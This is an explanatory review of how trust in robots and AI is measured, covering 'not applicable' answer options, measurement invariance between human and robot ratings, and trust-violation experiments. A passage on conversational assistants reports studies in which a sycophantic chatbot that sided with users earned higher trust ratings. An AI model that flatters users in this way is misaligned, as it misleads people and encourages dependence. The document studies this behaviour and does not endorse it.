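Most people who rate a robot know that it is one, unlike the participants who took Jairam for a person. But trust scales rarely let raters answer that a question does not apply to the robot. Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, added two such answers: "Non-applicable to this robot", for statements that might fit other robots in other situations, and "Non-applicable to robots in general", for statements that do not describe any robot well.

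### Two extra answers

In the first of the two studies, 78 people read a story online next to a picture of a non-humanoid robot. In the story, the robot guides the reader to a meeting room in an office building, but on the way it enters an unrelated room and spins around twice. After the meeting, a fire alarm goes off and smoke fills the office. The robot beckons in one direction, while a lit exit sign points in the other.

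Each person then answered one of four questionnaires about the robot. The first was the ten-item measure that Gallimore and colleagues used for their security robot, which covers willingness to rely on a robot. The second was a scale by Schaefer, on which people estimate what percentage of the time the robot will, for example, follow directions or malfunction. The other two were the halves of an early 20-word version of Malle and Ullman's questionnaire, one about being capable and reliable and the other about being sincere and ethical. The table gives the average share of items that people marked as not applicable.

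| Questionnaire | People | Not applicable to robots in general | Not applicable to this robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to rely on the robot | 20 | 0% | 2.0% |
| Percentage of the time | 16 | 0% | 14.7% |
| Capable and reliable | 21 | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| Sincere and ethical | 21 | 34.3% | 5.7% |

The 34.3 per cent comes from only 21 people, but the gap between it and the other three figures in its column is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001). Nine of the 21 people (42.8 per cent) chose "Non-applicable to robots in general" for "truthful", and the same number did so for "benevolent". The published figure for "principled" is 46.6 per cent, although ten people out of 21 would be 47.6 per cent. People differed widely in how many of the ten words they rejected (standard deviation 32.6 percentage points).

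People mostly chose the other option, that an item did not apply to this robot, when the item did not fit the robot's design. For instance, 38.1 per cent chose it for "can be confided in", which is sensible because the robot does not use language.

### One belief, opposite scores

Participants also explained each answer in their own words, and Chita-Tegmark and colleagues sorted the explanations for the words about sincerity and ethics. Some people said the quality belonged only to humans, and they gave neutral or low ratings or none at all. Others said robots lacked something the quality requires, such as a conscience, feelings, intentions or the ability to lie. Those who mentioned missing feelings gave low ratings, but those who said robots can't lie or mean harm gave high ones.

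One participant wrote, "I don't see how the robot can be disingenuous", and people who reasoned this way often agreed strongly that the robot was genuine or honest. Others redefined honesty for robots. One explained, "Even if they say something that is dishonest, it is honest to them." These participants tended to give moderately high ratings.

Suppose two people both believe that a robot has no intentions and therefore cannot lie. One concludes that it is perfectly honest and ticks 7 on a seven-point scale. The other thinks that honesty means telling the truth when one could have lied, so a robot cannot be honest, and ticks 1. The researcher records the greatest possible trust from one and the greatest possible distrust from the other, although they believe the same thing about the robot's intentions and might be equally willing to follow it out of a burning building. People also disagree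 about what honesty requires of a friend, for example over white lies, but they all assume that the friend can lie.

Some participants brought up the programming or the programmer, although neither appears in the story. When they mentioned the programming, they usually leaned towards agreement. When they saw the robot's qualities as reflecting its creator, their ratings varied, as they would if each person imagined a different creator. The remaining explanations were about the story itself. People who recalled the detour into the wrong room gave low ratings, and people who felt they knew too little about the robot tended to choose the midpoint.

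### A robot that makes a promise

In the second study, 126 participants each answered all four questionnaires, with the items in random order. About half read the evacuation story. The others read a version of the Yale game in which the humanoid robot breaks its promise and apologises for pressing the wrong button. Roughly half of each group could choose either of the two "not applicable" options, and the rest had to give a rating.

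Some readers could mark items as not applicable to robots in general or to the particular robot. Those who read the evacuation story marked 19.4 per cent of the sincere and ethical items as not applicable to robots in general and 12.5 per cent as not applicable to the particular robot. For the humanoid in the game story, the shares were 4.0 and 1.7 per cent. In all, people declined to rate almost a third of these items for the evacuation robot and less than 6 per cent for the humanoid.

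Chita-Tegmark and colleagues conclude that people have "very fragile mental models of robots", because opinions about what applies to robots in general should not depend on which robot someone has just read about. A kinder interpretation is that people were reasonably changing their opinions in response to a counterexample, since a robot that makes a promise is one to which "truthful" might apply. The promise may well have mattered most, because it was a statement that turned out to be false. But the robot's shape, speech, apology and task all changed together, so the study cannot separate their effects.

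The figure for the evacuation story was lower than before, at 19.4 per cent instead of 34.3 per cent. With groups of 32 and 21 people, this could be chance. It could also be because the first study, unlike ordinary surveys, required people to justify every answer, which may have made them think harder about whether a machine can have principles.

### Why a stable average can mislead

Forcing people to answer made no detectable difference to the average scores. For the evacuation robot, the sincere and ethical items averaged 4.03 out of 7 both with and without the extra options. For the humanoid, they averaged 3.20 with the options and 3.43 without. But each group had only about 30 people, and the true increase from forcing answers about the humanoid could be as large as 0.8.

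Even a stable average would not mean that everyone was answering the same question. If ten people are asked to rate a robot's honesty, six may think the word applies and give ratings that average 4, while the other four think it doesn't apply. If those four can opt out, the average is 4. If they can't, two may tick 7 because they think a robot cannot lie, and two may tick 1 because they think only people can be honest. The average is still 4, but four of the ten ratings now reflect opinions about the word "honest" rather than how far this robot's statements can be believed.

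Comparing robots on forced ratings can mislead researchers if people don't think the questions apply. The evacuation robot was rated more sincere and ethical than the humanoid (4.03 against 3.43), but its score is almost exactly the midpoint, and people who had the choice declined to rate it on nearly a third of the items. The humanoid's lower score is probably a better measure of perceived honesty, because most people thought the words applied and had just read about a broken promise.

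People who rated an item were more likely to choose the midpoint when many others had judged the item inapplicable. Based on the published coefficient for the sincere and ethical words, the odds of a midpoint rating were about 50% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of "not applicable" answers. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues suggest that some people use "neither disagree nor agree" to mean "I cannot rate this". If so, midpoint answers should be more common when people have no "not applicable" option, but the study found no significant difference. Some midpoint ratings may instead come from people who think the word applies but know too little about the robot to judge.

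Schaefer's percentage scale has no neutral option, and items that people often judged inapplicable received more answers of 0 per cent on it. For a robot that does not talk, 0 per cent may be the correct answer to how often it communicates with people, but that answer still lowers the robot's trust score.

### Keeping the questions

Chita-Tegmark and colleagues recommend keeping the questions and letting people decline them. In their proposed format, respondents either place the robot on a line from "dishonest" to "honest" or tick a box for not enough information, not applicable to this robot, or not applicable to robots in general. The line also makes answers easier to interpret. Someone who disagrees that a robot is honest may think that it deceives people or only that it is neither honest nor dishonest, but a mark near "dishonest" is very unlikely to mean that it is neither. They did not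 test this format in the study.

Malle and Ullman let respondents answer "Does Not Fit" to any item. They report that people regularly choose this answer more often for simpler robots, especially on the moral items. They also suggest leaving out whole subscales that fit the machine poorly. A study of self-driving cars might use only the performance items, while a study of a talking social robot might also need the moral ones.

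When some people opt out of a question, those who remain are not a random sample. If only people who readily see robots as social beings rate a robot's sincerity, the average describes them and not everyone who met the robot. Different people may rate a second robot, so part of the gap between the two averages could come from who chose to answer. Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting the share of "not applicable" answers beside every score. That share also shows how many people reject the question.

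### Dropping goodwill

*Mortal vs. Machine* (2025) proposes a ten-item scale that rates people and robots in the same words and leaves out benevolence. Five items measure ability, and five measure "value congruence", the belief that the person or robot weighs evidence, limits and goals in line with the respondent's own values. One example is a drug-dispensing robot on a children's ward that gives the right doses but keeps waking the children because it plans its routes for speed rather than quiet. The nurses override it because they disagree with its priorities, not because they doubt its accuracy.

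The paper drops benevolence mainly on the grounds that present robots cannot have genuine goodwill. It calls statements about an adviser's concern for the respondent's welfare "forced metaphors" when the adviser is a robot arm that stacks pallets. That is a good reason not to attribute goodwill to the arm, but it does not show that respondents never do.

Another reason is that such items draw many "not applicable" answers. The paper misreports its evidence for this. It reports that respondents in Chita-Tegmark and colleagues' experiments rejected nearly half of all benevolence-type items, but in fact nearly half of 21 people rejected a few particular words. Only one of the ten words in the benevolence-type half of the questionnaire, "benevolent", is plainly about goodwill. The average share of rejected items also fell to 4 per cent when the robot talked and made a promise. The paper mentions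 "high dropout" as well, but 78 of the 82 people recruited for the first study completed it.

*Mortal vs. Machine* accepts that a robot's politeness and apparent empathy make it seem warmer and make people more compliant. It argues that they have these effects because of what users infer about the people behind the robot, such as its designers and regulators. Some participants mentioned programmers, which gives this argument some support, but others reasoned only about what a robot is or what this one had done.

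The new scale is useful to an employer who wants to know why staff resist a robot. It is short, and it could show that warehouse workers think a machine is better than a colleague at the job but disagree with its priorities. It also avoids asking about feelings that most people would not expect such a machine to have. But it cannot show that someone wrongly believes a care robot is fond of them, which a manufacturer or a family might need to know. It would also miss a reason to distrust a colleague who follows every procedure and shares one's priorities but takes the credit for one's work.

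Some of the value items are also less about values than their name suggests. Two concern applying consistent rules and following agreed procedures. A machine can do both perfectly while serving priorities the respondent hates. A third concerns fairness in dealings with others. Gurney and colleagues made the opposite choice for their search robot, dropping fairness and keeping benevolence. Researchers disagree about which human qualities make sense for a robot, and nobody has shown that respondents find fairness easier to apply to one than goodwill.

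So far the scale is a proposal. *Mortal vs. Machine* contains no new data, takes most of its items from earlier questionnaires, and acknowledges that the set has not been fully validated. Until researchers give the ten items to people and analyse the answers, the two factors are a theory about how those answers will group together. The claim that everyone can answer every item about both humans and robots also needs testing, most simply by adding the "not applicable" options.

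### Do the questions suggest human traits?

Asking whether a robot is truthful may give people the idea that robots can be truthful. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues warn that researchers should detect this kind of trust without suggesting it, but neither of their studies measured this effect. A researcher could measure it by asking half the participants to describe the robot in their own words before answering the honesty items and the other half to do so afterwards, then comparing the descriptions.

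The closest evidence comes from descriptions of robots rather than questionnaire items. In an experiment in *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020), people saw a picture of a Nao, the small humanoid from the support-group study, with a text that presented it as having more or less of a mind. They then rated its mental capacities. The paper concludes that such descriptions, and the robot's behaviour, influence how much of a mind people see in a robot in virtual settings but not in real-world ones. Questionnaire items probably have a smaller effect, because a single adjective in a list is a much weaker hint than a description. But many trust studies, including both of Chita-Tegmark and colleagues', take place online, where people seem easier to influence.

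Some questionnaire items explicitly treat the machine as a person. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, developed a 22-item scale with large samples in China and the United States. One item reads in part, "he/she would not criticize me in front of other people", where "he/she" is the AI. Dropping such items removes the suggestion that the AI is like a person. Adding a "not applicable" box may weaken it, because respondents can see that they are free to reject the idea.

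### Assistants that hold a conversation

If a single scripted promise can make honesty seem more applicable to a robot, a system that converses freely through a language model might too. People do answer such questions about chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or wrong. They then rated the chatbot on items from the second version of Malle and Ullman's questionnaire, including "truthful", "genuine" and "has goodwill".

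When the chatbot took the participant's side, moral trust was 9 per cent higher and performance trust was 8 per cent higher. The nearly equal increases suggest that people were partly rewarding a chatbot that agreed with them. In written impressions after the conversation, some participants who had met the agreeable version called it "fair" or praised its "honest assessment". They chose these words themselves, so the vocabulary of honesty does not come only from questionnaires. However, an "honest assessment" might just mean an accurate one.

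Reminding people that they are talking to a machine seems to make little difference. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a conflict, and it always took their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on moral trust. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations and performance trust by 0.11. These effects are small, but a measure of honesty should fall when people have a reason to doubt what the chatbot tells them.

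Neither paper's main text gives the number of people who thought the words did not fit, so the results cannot be compared with the 34.3 or 4.0 per cent. To find out whether language models have made the items more applicable, researchers would need to offer the opt-outs to people who had talked with both a robot that uses a language model and one that does not.

Ratings alone are hard to interpret. Pitts and Motamedi (2025), in *Understanding human-AI trust in education*, asked 229 American undergraduates to rate AI chatbots on a five-point scale. The integrity items averaged 3.0, the midpoint, and the benevolence items 3.3, compared with 3.8 for items on whether the chatbot had the functions the students needed. The standard deviations for integrity were between 1.1 and 1.2, so the students did not all choose the midpoint. They may have held different views of the chatbot's integrity, or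 some may have given high ratings and others low ones for the reasons that Chita-Tegmark's participants gave.

Sun and colleagues found that their benevolence and integrity items formed a single factor. Most of these items describe an AI that will not reveal the user's secrets, ridicule their worries or criticise them in public. A user can agree because the AI seems loyal, or because software does not gossip. The scale's plainest statement about goodwill, that the user's needs and desires are very important to the AI, grouped instead with statements such as "AI is my close friend". People who think an AI cares about them apparently tend to feel attached to it, while a wider group will agree that it keeps secrets.

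Experience may also matter. In a survey of 1,000 Americans, *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and Golino, 2025) found lower trust among people who had never used a language model. Using one may make trust seem more natural, or people who distrust them may stay away. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) studied a family healthcare robot that contradicts a person's memory, and found that neither the robot's sociability nor its transparency significantly affected any of the five trust subscales.

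In the interviews about emotional support in *Generative Confidants* (2026), most participants described generative AI in both human and mechanical terms. One compared ChatGPT's attempts at casual speech to a father using young people's slang, and another called the technology "Google but times 100". Some trusted the AI to be objective because it was not human, much as Chita-Tegmark's participants called a robot honest because it could not lie. Another participant also recognized that it was a machine, but said that "the same kind of trust" was impossible because everything it produced was generated.

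## Does the same score mean the same thing for a person and a robot?

The highest average that any group of players gave Echo on the DTS was 3.54 out of 7. On the shortened Polish version, people gave their partners an average of about 4.2 per statement. The difference between these averages is not a reliable measure of how much more people trust their partners than a robot that has just broken a promise, because the two studies differ in language, setting and number of statements. Even if people rated a person and a robot on the same statements in the same setting, a 4 might not stand for the same amount of trust in both.

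Trust scores for a person and a robot are comparable only if the questionnaire has measurement invariance, which means that its scores relate to trust in the same way for both.

### From trust to an answer

Factor analysis treats each answer as a sum:

answer = intercept + loading × underlying trust + error

Underlying trust is the factor the scale is meant to measure. It has no natural unit, so researchers have to choose where zero lies, for example at the average trust in a human colleague. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose underlying trust is zero. The loading is how many points the answer rises when underlying trust rises by one unit. (The loadings in the first section were standardised, which normally keeps them between −1 and 1.) The error covers everything else that affected the answer, such as a misread word.

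Items can differ in both intercept and loading. "I can trust my partner completely" probably has a lower intercept than a statement about fair treatment, because it takes more trust to agree with it. Scores for a person and a robot can still be compared as long as each item has the same intercept and loading for both. Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance, and each includes the requirements of the one before.

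| Level | What must be the same for both referents | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | The structure of trust |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly trust is related to other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average trust |

Even configural equivalence can fail to hold. *Instruments for Measuring Psychological Dimensions in Human-Robot Interaction*, a systematic review, describes a questionnaire about people's confidence in dealing with robots. Its items formed two factors at first, but that structure fitted a second sample badly, and a shortened version had only one factor.

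The *Interpersonal Trust Short Scale (KUSIV3)*, a set of three questions about trust in people generally, showed metric invariance between the United Kingdom and Germany. Researchers can therefore compare how closely trust is related to, say, income in the two countries. Metric invariance alone does not show which country is more trusting.

### Two worked examples

Suppose that a scale has eight items, all with an intercept of 4 and a loading of 1 when they are about a colleague. A respondent whose underlying trust is zero will average 4, if the errors cancel out. The same respondent trusts a robot exactly as much. Five of the items work as before, but the other three are about sincerity and kindness, and their intercepts are one point lower because the respondent hesitates to use such words for a machine. The robot's average is

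(5 × 4 + 3 × 3) / 8 = 3.625

which is 0.375 points below the colleague's, although underlying trust is equal. A larger sample would not help. It would only make the false difference more statistically significant.

Unequal intercepts can also hide a real difference. If the three items had intercepts one point higher for the robot, and the respondent trusted it 0.375 units less than the person, the two averages would be the same. Shifts can also cancel each other out, as they might for the DTS items about selfishness and consideration, so that the average is right even though neither item is comparable.

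Unequal loadings have a different effect. Suppose all the intercepts are 4 for both referents, but four of the eight items have a loading of 0.5 for the robot. Perhaps these items are about goodwill, and people's answers to them change little even when they trust the robot a great deal. The average loading is then 0.75 for the robot and 1 for the colleague.

| Underlying trust | Colleague's average score | Robot's average score |
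|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| +2 | 6.0 | 5.5 |

The robot scores lower than an equally trusted colleague when trust is high, and higher when trust is low. If both make a serious mistake and underlying trust in each falls from +2 to −2, the colleague's score falls by four points and the robot's by only three. The whole difference comes from the questionnaire, but a researcher might conclude that people forgive robots more easily.

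### How researchers test for invariance

The usual method is confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers decide beforehand which items belong to which factor and then check how well that model fits the answers. They first fit the model to both groups of answers, requiring only that the same items belong to the same factors. Then they require equal loadings, and after that equal intercepts. Each added requirement usually makes the fit a little worse, and researchers accept it if the loss is small.

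*The positive–negative–competence (PNC) model of psychological responses to representations of robots* gives an example of a full test, applied to a questionnaire about people's responses to robots. It uses three indices of fit. CFI normally runs from 0 to 1 and should be high, while RMSEA and SRMR should be low. The configural model had to have a CFI above .90, an RMSEA below .06 and an SRMR below .05. At each further level, CFI could change by no more than .010 and RMSEA by no more than .015. SRMR could change by no more than .030 at the metric level and .015 at the scalar level.

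The questionnaire passed at all three levels in comparisons between British and American respondents, men and women, younger and older people, and people with and without a job. It also passed in a comparison between two sets of robot examples. This last test comes closest to comparing trust in a person with trust in a robot, but both sets contained only robots.

Even a scale that passes at the scalar level may not be fully comparable, because an invariance test can detect that some items behave differently from the rest, but not that all of them have shifted together. Suppose people give any machine one point less than a person on all eight items because they are reluctant to praise machines. If every loading is 1, their answers will be the same as if they trusted machines one unit less. The two explanations cannot be distinguished from the answers alone, so the whole gap will appear in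 the model as a difference in trust.

### Tests that change the country or the task

Researchers have mostly tested trust scales for machines across groups of users or types of task. *Measurement Equivalence of the System Trustworthiness Scale Across Tasks* reports the first invariance test of a recent scale for rating a system's trustworthiness. The scale passed across two tasks, which supports comparing its scores between them. Sun and colleagues say that many AI trust scales lack consistent validation, including invariance testing. They gave their own scale to people in China and the United States, but it is about generative AI, so no one used it to rate a person.

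Malle and Ullman designed their questionnaire for people as well as robots, so it would be an obvious candidate for a test with both. However, the HRI Scale Database's review of the 16-item version records a measure of reliability but no test of validity. *Mortal vs. Machine* sets out to compare a robot with a human co-worker "on identical terms". Identical wording is necessary for this but not sufficient, as in the first worked example, where the respondent read the same eight statements about the person and the robot.

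### The closest test of people against machines

Very few studies appear to have tested the same scale for measuring trust in people and trust in machines. Scholz, Kraus and Miller (2024) came closest in *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology*. They studied the propensity to trust people or technology in general, so their results do not directly concern trust in a particular robot.

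They collected 609 items from 52 existing trust scales and cut them to 47, rewording some and adding a few. Nine items were about benevolence, ten about integrity, 13 about competence and 15 about "trusting stance", a tendency to choose trust as a strategy and feel good about it. They worded every item once for humans and once for automated technological systems, and 669 British adults answered both versions.

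Scholz and colleagues then compared six possible structures. The same one gave the best balance of fit and simplicity for both technology and humans. It had a general factor for all 47 items and a smaller specific factor for each of the four groups of items. The general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation the model explained for technology and 68 per cent for humans. The items' median loading on it was .59 for technology and .58 for humans.

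This is good evidence for the configural level, but it does not establish the next two levels, because Scholz and colleagues fitted separate models for humans and technology without requiring equal loadings or intercepts. The nearly equal medians are encouraging, but individual items could still have quite different loadings. For example, an item about kindness might have a much higher loading for people, and an item about competence a much higher loading for technology.

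The two general factors correlated at .45, so people who readily trust other people also tend to trust technology somewhat more. This correlation isn't evidence for or against invariance, because two measures can be comparable and still correlate weakly. For example, height in childhood might correlate weakly with height in old age because some people's rank changes.

Scholz and colleagues put their data and analysis scripts online, so other researchers could run the metric and scalar tests without recruiting anyone. They would have to allow for correlated errors between the two versions of each item, because the same people answered both. Someone who dislikes the word "honest", for instance, may mark it low for both humans and technology.

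### What published comparisons assume

Comparing average trust in a person and a machine assumes scalar invariance, meaning that the same level of trust produces the same expected score for both. Finding a single strong factor, as Birmingham and colleagues did for their support-group robot, is not enough to justify that assumption.

Georganta and Ulfert's (2024) experiment in *Would you trust an AI team member?* shows how much depends on the assumption that the same score means the same thing for a person and a robot. In their first study, 247 pairs of people, mostly students, planned a fitness app by text chat, with one person as the designer and the other as the software developer. In about half the pairs, the developer posed as an AI. All the developers had practised writing in a style that people might expect from an AI, so the main difference between the two conditions was whether the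 designer believed the developer was one.

The designers rated their partners on a questionnaire about trust between colleagues, which separates cognitive trust from affective trust. On a five-point scale, cognitive trust averaged 3.95 for the supposed AI and 4.25 for the human partner, a significant difference. Affective trust averaged 3.40 for the supposed AI and 3.51 for the human partner, and this difference was not significant.

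Georganta and Ulfert used confirmatory factor analysis, but they fitted one model to all 247 designers together, which assumes that the items work the same way in both conditions. The fit was also mixed. The model they chose missed their limits for CFI (.911, with at least .95 acceptable) and RMSEA (.073, with at most .05 acceptable), but it met their limit for SRMR and fitted clearly better than a single-factor model.

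The cognitive scale had five items after a reverse-scored one was removed, so a gap of 0.30 in the average score is a gap of 1.5 points in the total. Two items with intercepts 0.75 points lower for an AI would be enough to produce that gap. Nobody knows whether any items had lower intercepts for the AI.

The developers also rated the designers, who were human in both conditions. Developers who had posed as an AI gave their partners an average of 3.92 for cognitive trust, compared with 4.17 from those who had not. This gap is nearly as large as the one in the designers' ratings, even though the developers were all rating people. Pretending to be an AI may have made the developers feel more distant from their partners, or the designers may have treated a supposed AI less warmly. Either way, a lower average in a team with an AI does not always reflect less trust in the AI.

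Smaller studies leave even more doubt. In an experiment in *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), 33 people had an AI partner, 34 had a robot and 33 had a human. Afterwards they rated their partner on eight words from Malle and Ullman's questionnaire, four about reliability and four about competence. On a scale from 0 to 7, the robot averaged 3.87, the AI 3.57 and the human 3.31.

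All eight words are about performance, so they ought to be easier to apply to a robot than words about honesty, but people might apply them too readily. Suppose people give any machine one extra point on each of "reliable", "predictable", "dependable" and "consistent" because machines are supposed to be like that. The average over the eight words would rise by 0.5, nearly the whole gap of 0.56 between the robot and the human. With about 33 people in each group, the gap could also be due to chance.

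### Do different scales agree about the same robot?

Participants in the wait-time experiment also rated their trust during the task, and the order changed. The robot scored lowest at 3.30, compared with 3.66 for the human and 3.72 for the AI. The gap between the robot and the human was slightly less than two standard errors on both measures, based on the published averages and standard deviations, so the reversal may not be real. Still, a researcher who used only one measure could have reported that people trusted the robot more than the human, or less, depending on the measure.

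Kessler, Larios and colleagues (2017), in *A Comparison Of Trust Measures In Human–Robot Interaction Scenarios*, found a similar conflict when they measured trust in the same human–robot scenario with a scale for automation and a scale for robots. The two scales gave different results, even though robots are a type of automation. Kessler and colleagues suggest that the scales may measure separate things, in which case researchers cannot swap one for the other. *Multilevel Confirmatory Factor Analysis Reveals Two Distinct Human–Automation Trust Constructs* reached much the same conclusion about two scales both written for automation.

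By contrast, *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* (2022) found that three measures were equally sensitive to changes in trust: two validated questionnaires, one of them Malle and Ullman's, and a single question. The study used a scenario about COVID-19 triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, that contained a distinct break in trust. For scenarios with such a break, the paper recommends the single question when a long questionnaire would be impractical, as in studies outside the laboratory.

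These findings are compatible. When a robot makes an obvious and serious error, people are likely to think worse of its competence, its reliability and perhaps everything else about it, so any measure connected with these beliefs will fall. But two trust scales can be equally sensitive to an error without having interchangeable scores, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers both rise on a hot day but give different readings. Differences between scales should matter most when an event affects only one belief, for example when a competent robot turns out to have lied.

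A sensitive scale can also fail to show which belief has changed. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* tested the widely used scale by Jian and colleagues on several AI applications. Average trust was higher for systems with good performance in one study and for systems with high integrity in another. A measure of overall trust should detect both differences, but a skilled, dishonest system and an honest, unskilled one could get the same total.

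A comparison of trust in people and robots must at least use the same scale for both. If employees rate a colleague on a workplace questionnaire and a robot on an automation scale, the difference between the two scores has no clear meaning, even if both scales run from 1 to 7.

### Before comparing averages

A researcher comparing trust in people and robots should first design the study so that both do the same task equally well and the statements about them differ only in the name. Randomly assigning each respondent to rate either the person or the robot keeps the analysis simple. Asking everyone about both requires fewer respondents, but the model then has to allow for correlated errors, and respondents may notice the comparison and exaggerate the difference.

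Most existing comparisons are too small for an invariance test. A one-factor model with eight items has eight loadings, eight intercepts and eight error variances to estimate for each referent, or 24 numbers from perhaps 33 people. If answers to an item have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95 per cent margin of error for the difference between the item's two averages is about 0.72 points with 33 people per referent and about 0.29 with 200. Two hundred per referent is a common rule of thumb, but a simulation based on the expected loadings gives a better estimate of the sample size needed. Subgroups need enough people too. One study in *The positive–negative–competence (PNC) model of psychological responses to representations of robots* had too few people who used robots at work to test that group.

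If the scale fails at the scalar level, the researcher can look for the items responsible and let their intercepts differ. This is called freeing the items, and the result is partial invariance. The comparison of average trust then depends on the remaining items, which serve as anchors. In the first worked example, freeing the three items about sincerity and kindness would correctly show that underlying trust is equal.

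The choice of anchors is partly a matter of judgement. The same answers would fit just as well if the three items were the anchors and the other five were free. Estimated trust in the robot would then be one unit lower, and the five free items would have intercepts one point higher for robots than for people. Researchers usually use the larger group of items as anchors, but that may be the wrong choice. They need evidence from outside this data to justify their choice, such as interviews about what respondents took each item to mean.

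Broad statements about trust may not be safe anchors, even though they mention neither honesty nor skill. Scholz and colleagues tried six items that asked directly about people's tendency to trust. The items did not fit a single factor acceptably for either humans (RMSEA = .182) or technology (RMSEA = .137).

Freeing an item keeps it in the questionnaire, so it can still help distinguish people who trust the robot from people who do not. Dropping an item, such as a statement about turning up to meetings, makes more sense if it has no common meaning for a person and a robot. But if all the dropped items are about goodwill, the researcher is comparing something narrower than trust and should say so.

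Respondents' opinions about which items apply are only a partial guide. Scholz and colleagues asked participants whether they could answer the benevolence and integrity items about technology, and about 35 per cent of the items failed this test. Yet the study's conclusions stayed the same when they kept only the items that at least three quarters of people found answerable. They recommend keeping the other items too, and warn that a "not applicable" option makes many common statistical methods hard to use. Their procedure is a reasonable compromise. Everyone rates every item first and says later which ones they could answer, so the researcher has a complete set of ratings and knows which items people doubted they could answer. The data still include ratings that people would have preferred not to give.

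The published report should include the exact wording for each referent, the number of people who rated each, and the fit indices at all three levels. It should name every item the researcher freed or dropped, explain why, and give the difference in average trust before and after these changes. If the difference disappears when three items are freed, readers should know that it depended on those items.

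When scalar invariance fails and no convincing anchors remain, researchers can still compare changes in trust. Suppose people rate a colleague and a robot before and after the same mistake. In the first worked example, the robot's score is 0.375 points too low both times, so the measured drop is correct. This requires equal loadings, because unequal ones would distort the change, as in the second example. It also requires that the mistake not alter the intercepts. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues found that people were more willing to apply words about honesty to a robot that had made and broken a promise, so a failure may change how people understand the questions as well as how much they trust the robot.

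## Are people and robots judged differently after the same failure?

Two theories make different predictions about what happens when a person and a robot fail in the same way. One, called "computers as social actors", holds that people apply social rules to machines without thinking about it. *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) describes the experiments behind this theory, in which people were polite to computers, returned their favours and applied gender stereotypes to them. The same people said afterwards that computers have no feelings or sense of self. If people treat robots this way too, a robot should lose about as much trust as a person would after the same failure.

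According to the unique-agent hypothesis, people judge machines by different expectations than they apply to other people. Researchers have paid most attention to the perfect automation schema, the belief that automated systems hardly ever make errors. Someone who believes this should trust a machine more than a person at first, but lose more trust when the machine fails than when a person does, because they already expect people to make mistakes.

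The schema concerns performance, so it doesn't clearly predict how people will react to selfishness or dishonesty. People hold robots less morally accountable than humans for the same behaviour, and may think that something without intentions can't betray them. A broken promise might therefore damage trust in a person more than trust in a robot. This makes the unique-agent hypothesis hard to refute, because a larger drop in trust for either the robot or the person would count as support.

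### Advice that gets worse

An early test supported the schema. In three experiments, *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) had people work out the next number in a pattern of digits with advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. The advice gradually became less reliable. According to Alarcon's summary, people trusted the computer most at the start and followed its advice more often, but their trust in it also fell fastest.

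de Visser and colleagues call resistance to such a fall "trust resilience", and found more of it for human-like advisers, especially when people were more uncertain. The differences largely disappeared when the advisers behaved in a human-like way to repair trust. The two theories may therefore apply to different machines, with people using social rules for those that seem human and separate expectations for those that don't.

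Simple human-like touches may not be enough to make a machine seem human, however. In *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley found that such touches did not improve trust in an automated agent either. An adviser can fail at the number task only by being wrong, so the task can't show how people react to a machine that seems selfish or dishonest.

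### Three reasons for the same loss

Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory used an investment game called Checkmate to study all three kinds of failure. The participant is the "banker" and the partner is the "runner". In the laboratory, the banker starts with $50 of real money, apparently earned by solving some maths problems. After a practice round, they play five rounds, each with the same steps:

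1. The runner announces a level of risk and promises a return. The runner always chose moderate risk, at which a loan could shrink to half its value or double.
2. The banker decides how much to lend, up to $7 or $13 depending on the study.
3. The runner has two minutes to collect boxes in a virtual maze. The banker watches from above and can see how many boxes the runner collects, but not how much money they earn.
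4. The runner sends money back, which may be less than promised.
5. The banker rates the runner.

The runner is either a Nao, the small humanoid robot from the support-group study, or a person working for the researchers. The researchers recorded all the runner's moves in advance, so neither really plays. The runner keeps its promise in the first two rounds, fails in the third and fourth, and keeps it again in the fifth.

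In the failed rounds, the banker gets back only half the loan, so a banker who lends $6 loses $3. The apparent reason for the loss varies. A runner that lacks ability bumps into buildings and searches areas with no boxes. A runner that lacks benevolence collects mostly red boxes, which earn money only for the runner, instead of blue and white boxes, which earn money both players can share. A runner that lacks integrity collects as many boxes as before but sends back less than it promised.

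The loss is always the same, so differences between the three conditions must come from how the runner behaved. It is less certain that bankers understood the behaviour as intended. Alarcon first tried the three failures online with human partners only. Poor performance reduced every rating and the size of the loans more than the other two failures did. Those two, collecting red boxes and breaking a promise, had indistinguishable effects. Alarcon suspected that some people had forgotten what the colours meant, and added a reminder for later studies.

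The game also suits people better than robots, because a robot has no use for money it keeps. The researchers acknowledge that this may have confused participants.

### What the Air Force studies found

*Exploring the differential effects of trust violations in human-human and human-robot interactions* (Alarcon, Gibson and colleagues, 2021) reports the first comparison, which came before the three separate failures. In its version of the game, the partner returned less than promised, with no sign of why. This lowered people's ratings of the partner's trustworthiness, their willingness to be vulnerable and the trust they showed in the game. None of the three measures differed significantly between human and robot partners over time. The researchers took this as support for computers as social actors. However, the partner's performance never got worse, so the study did not test the situation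 in which the perfect automation schema predicts a difference.

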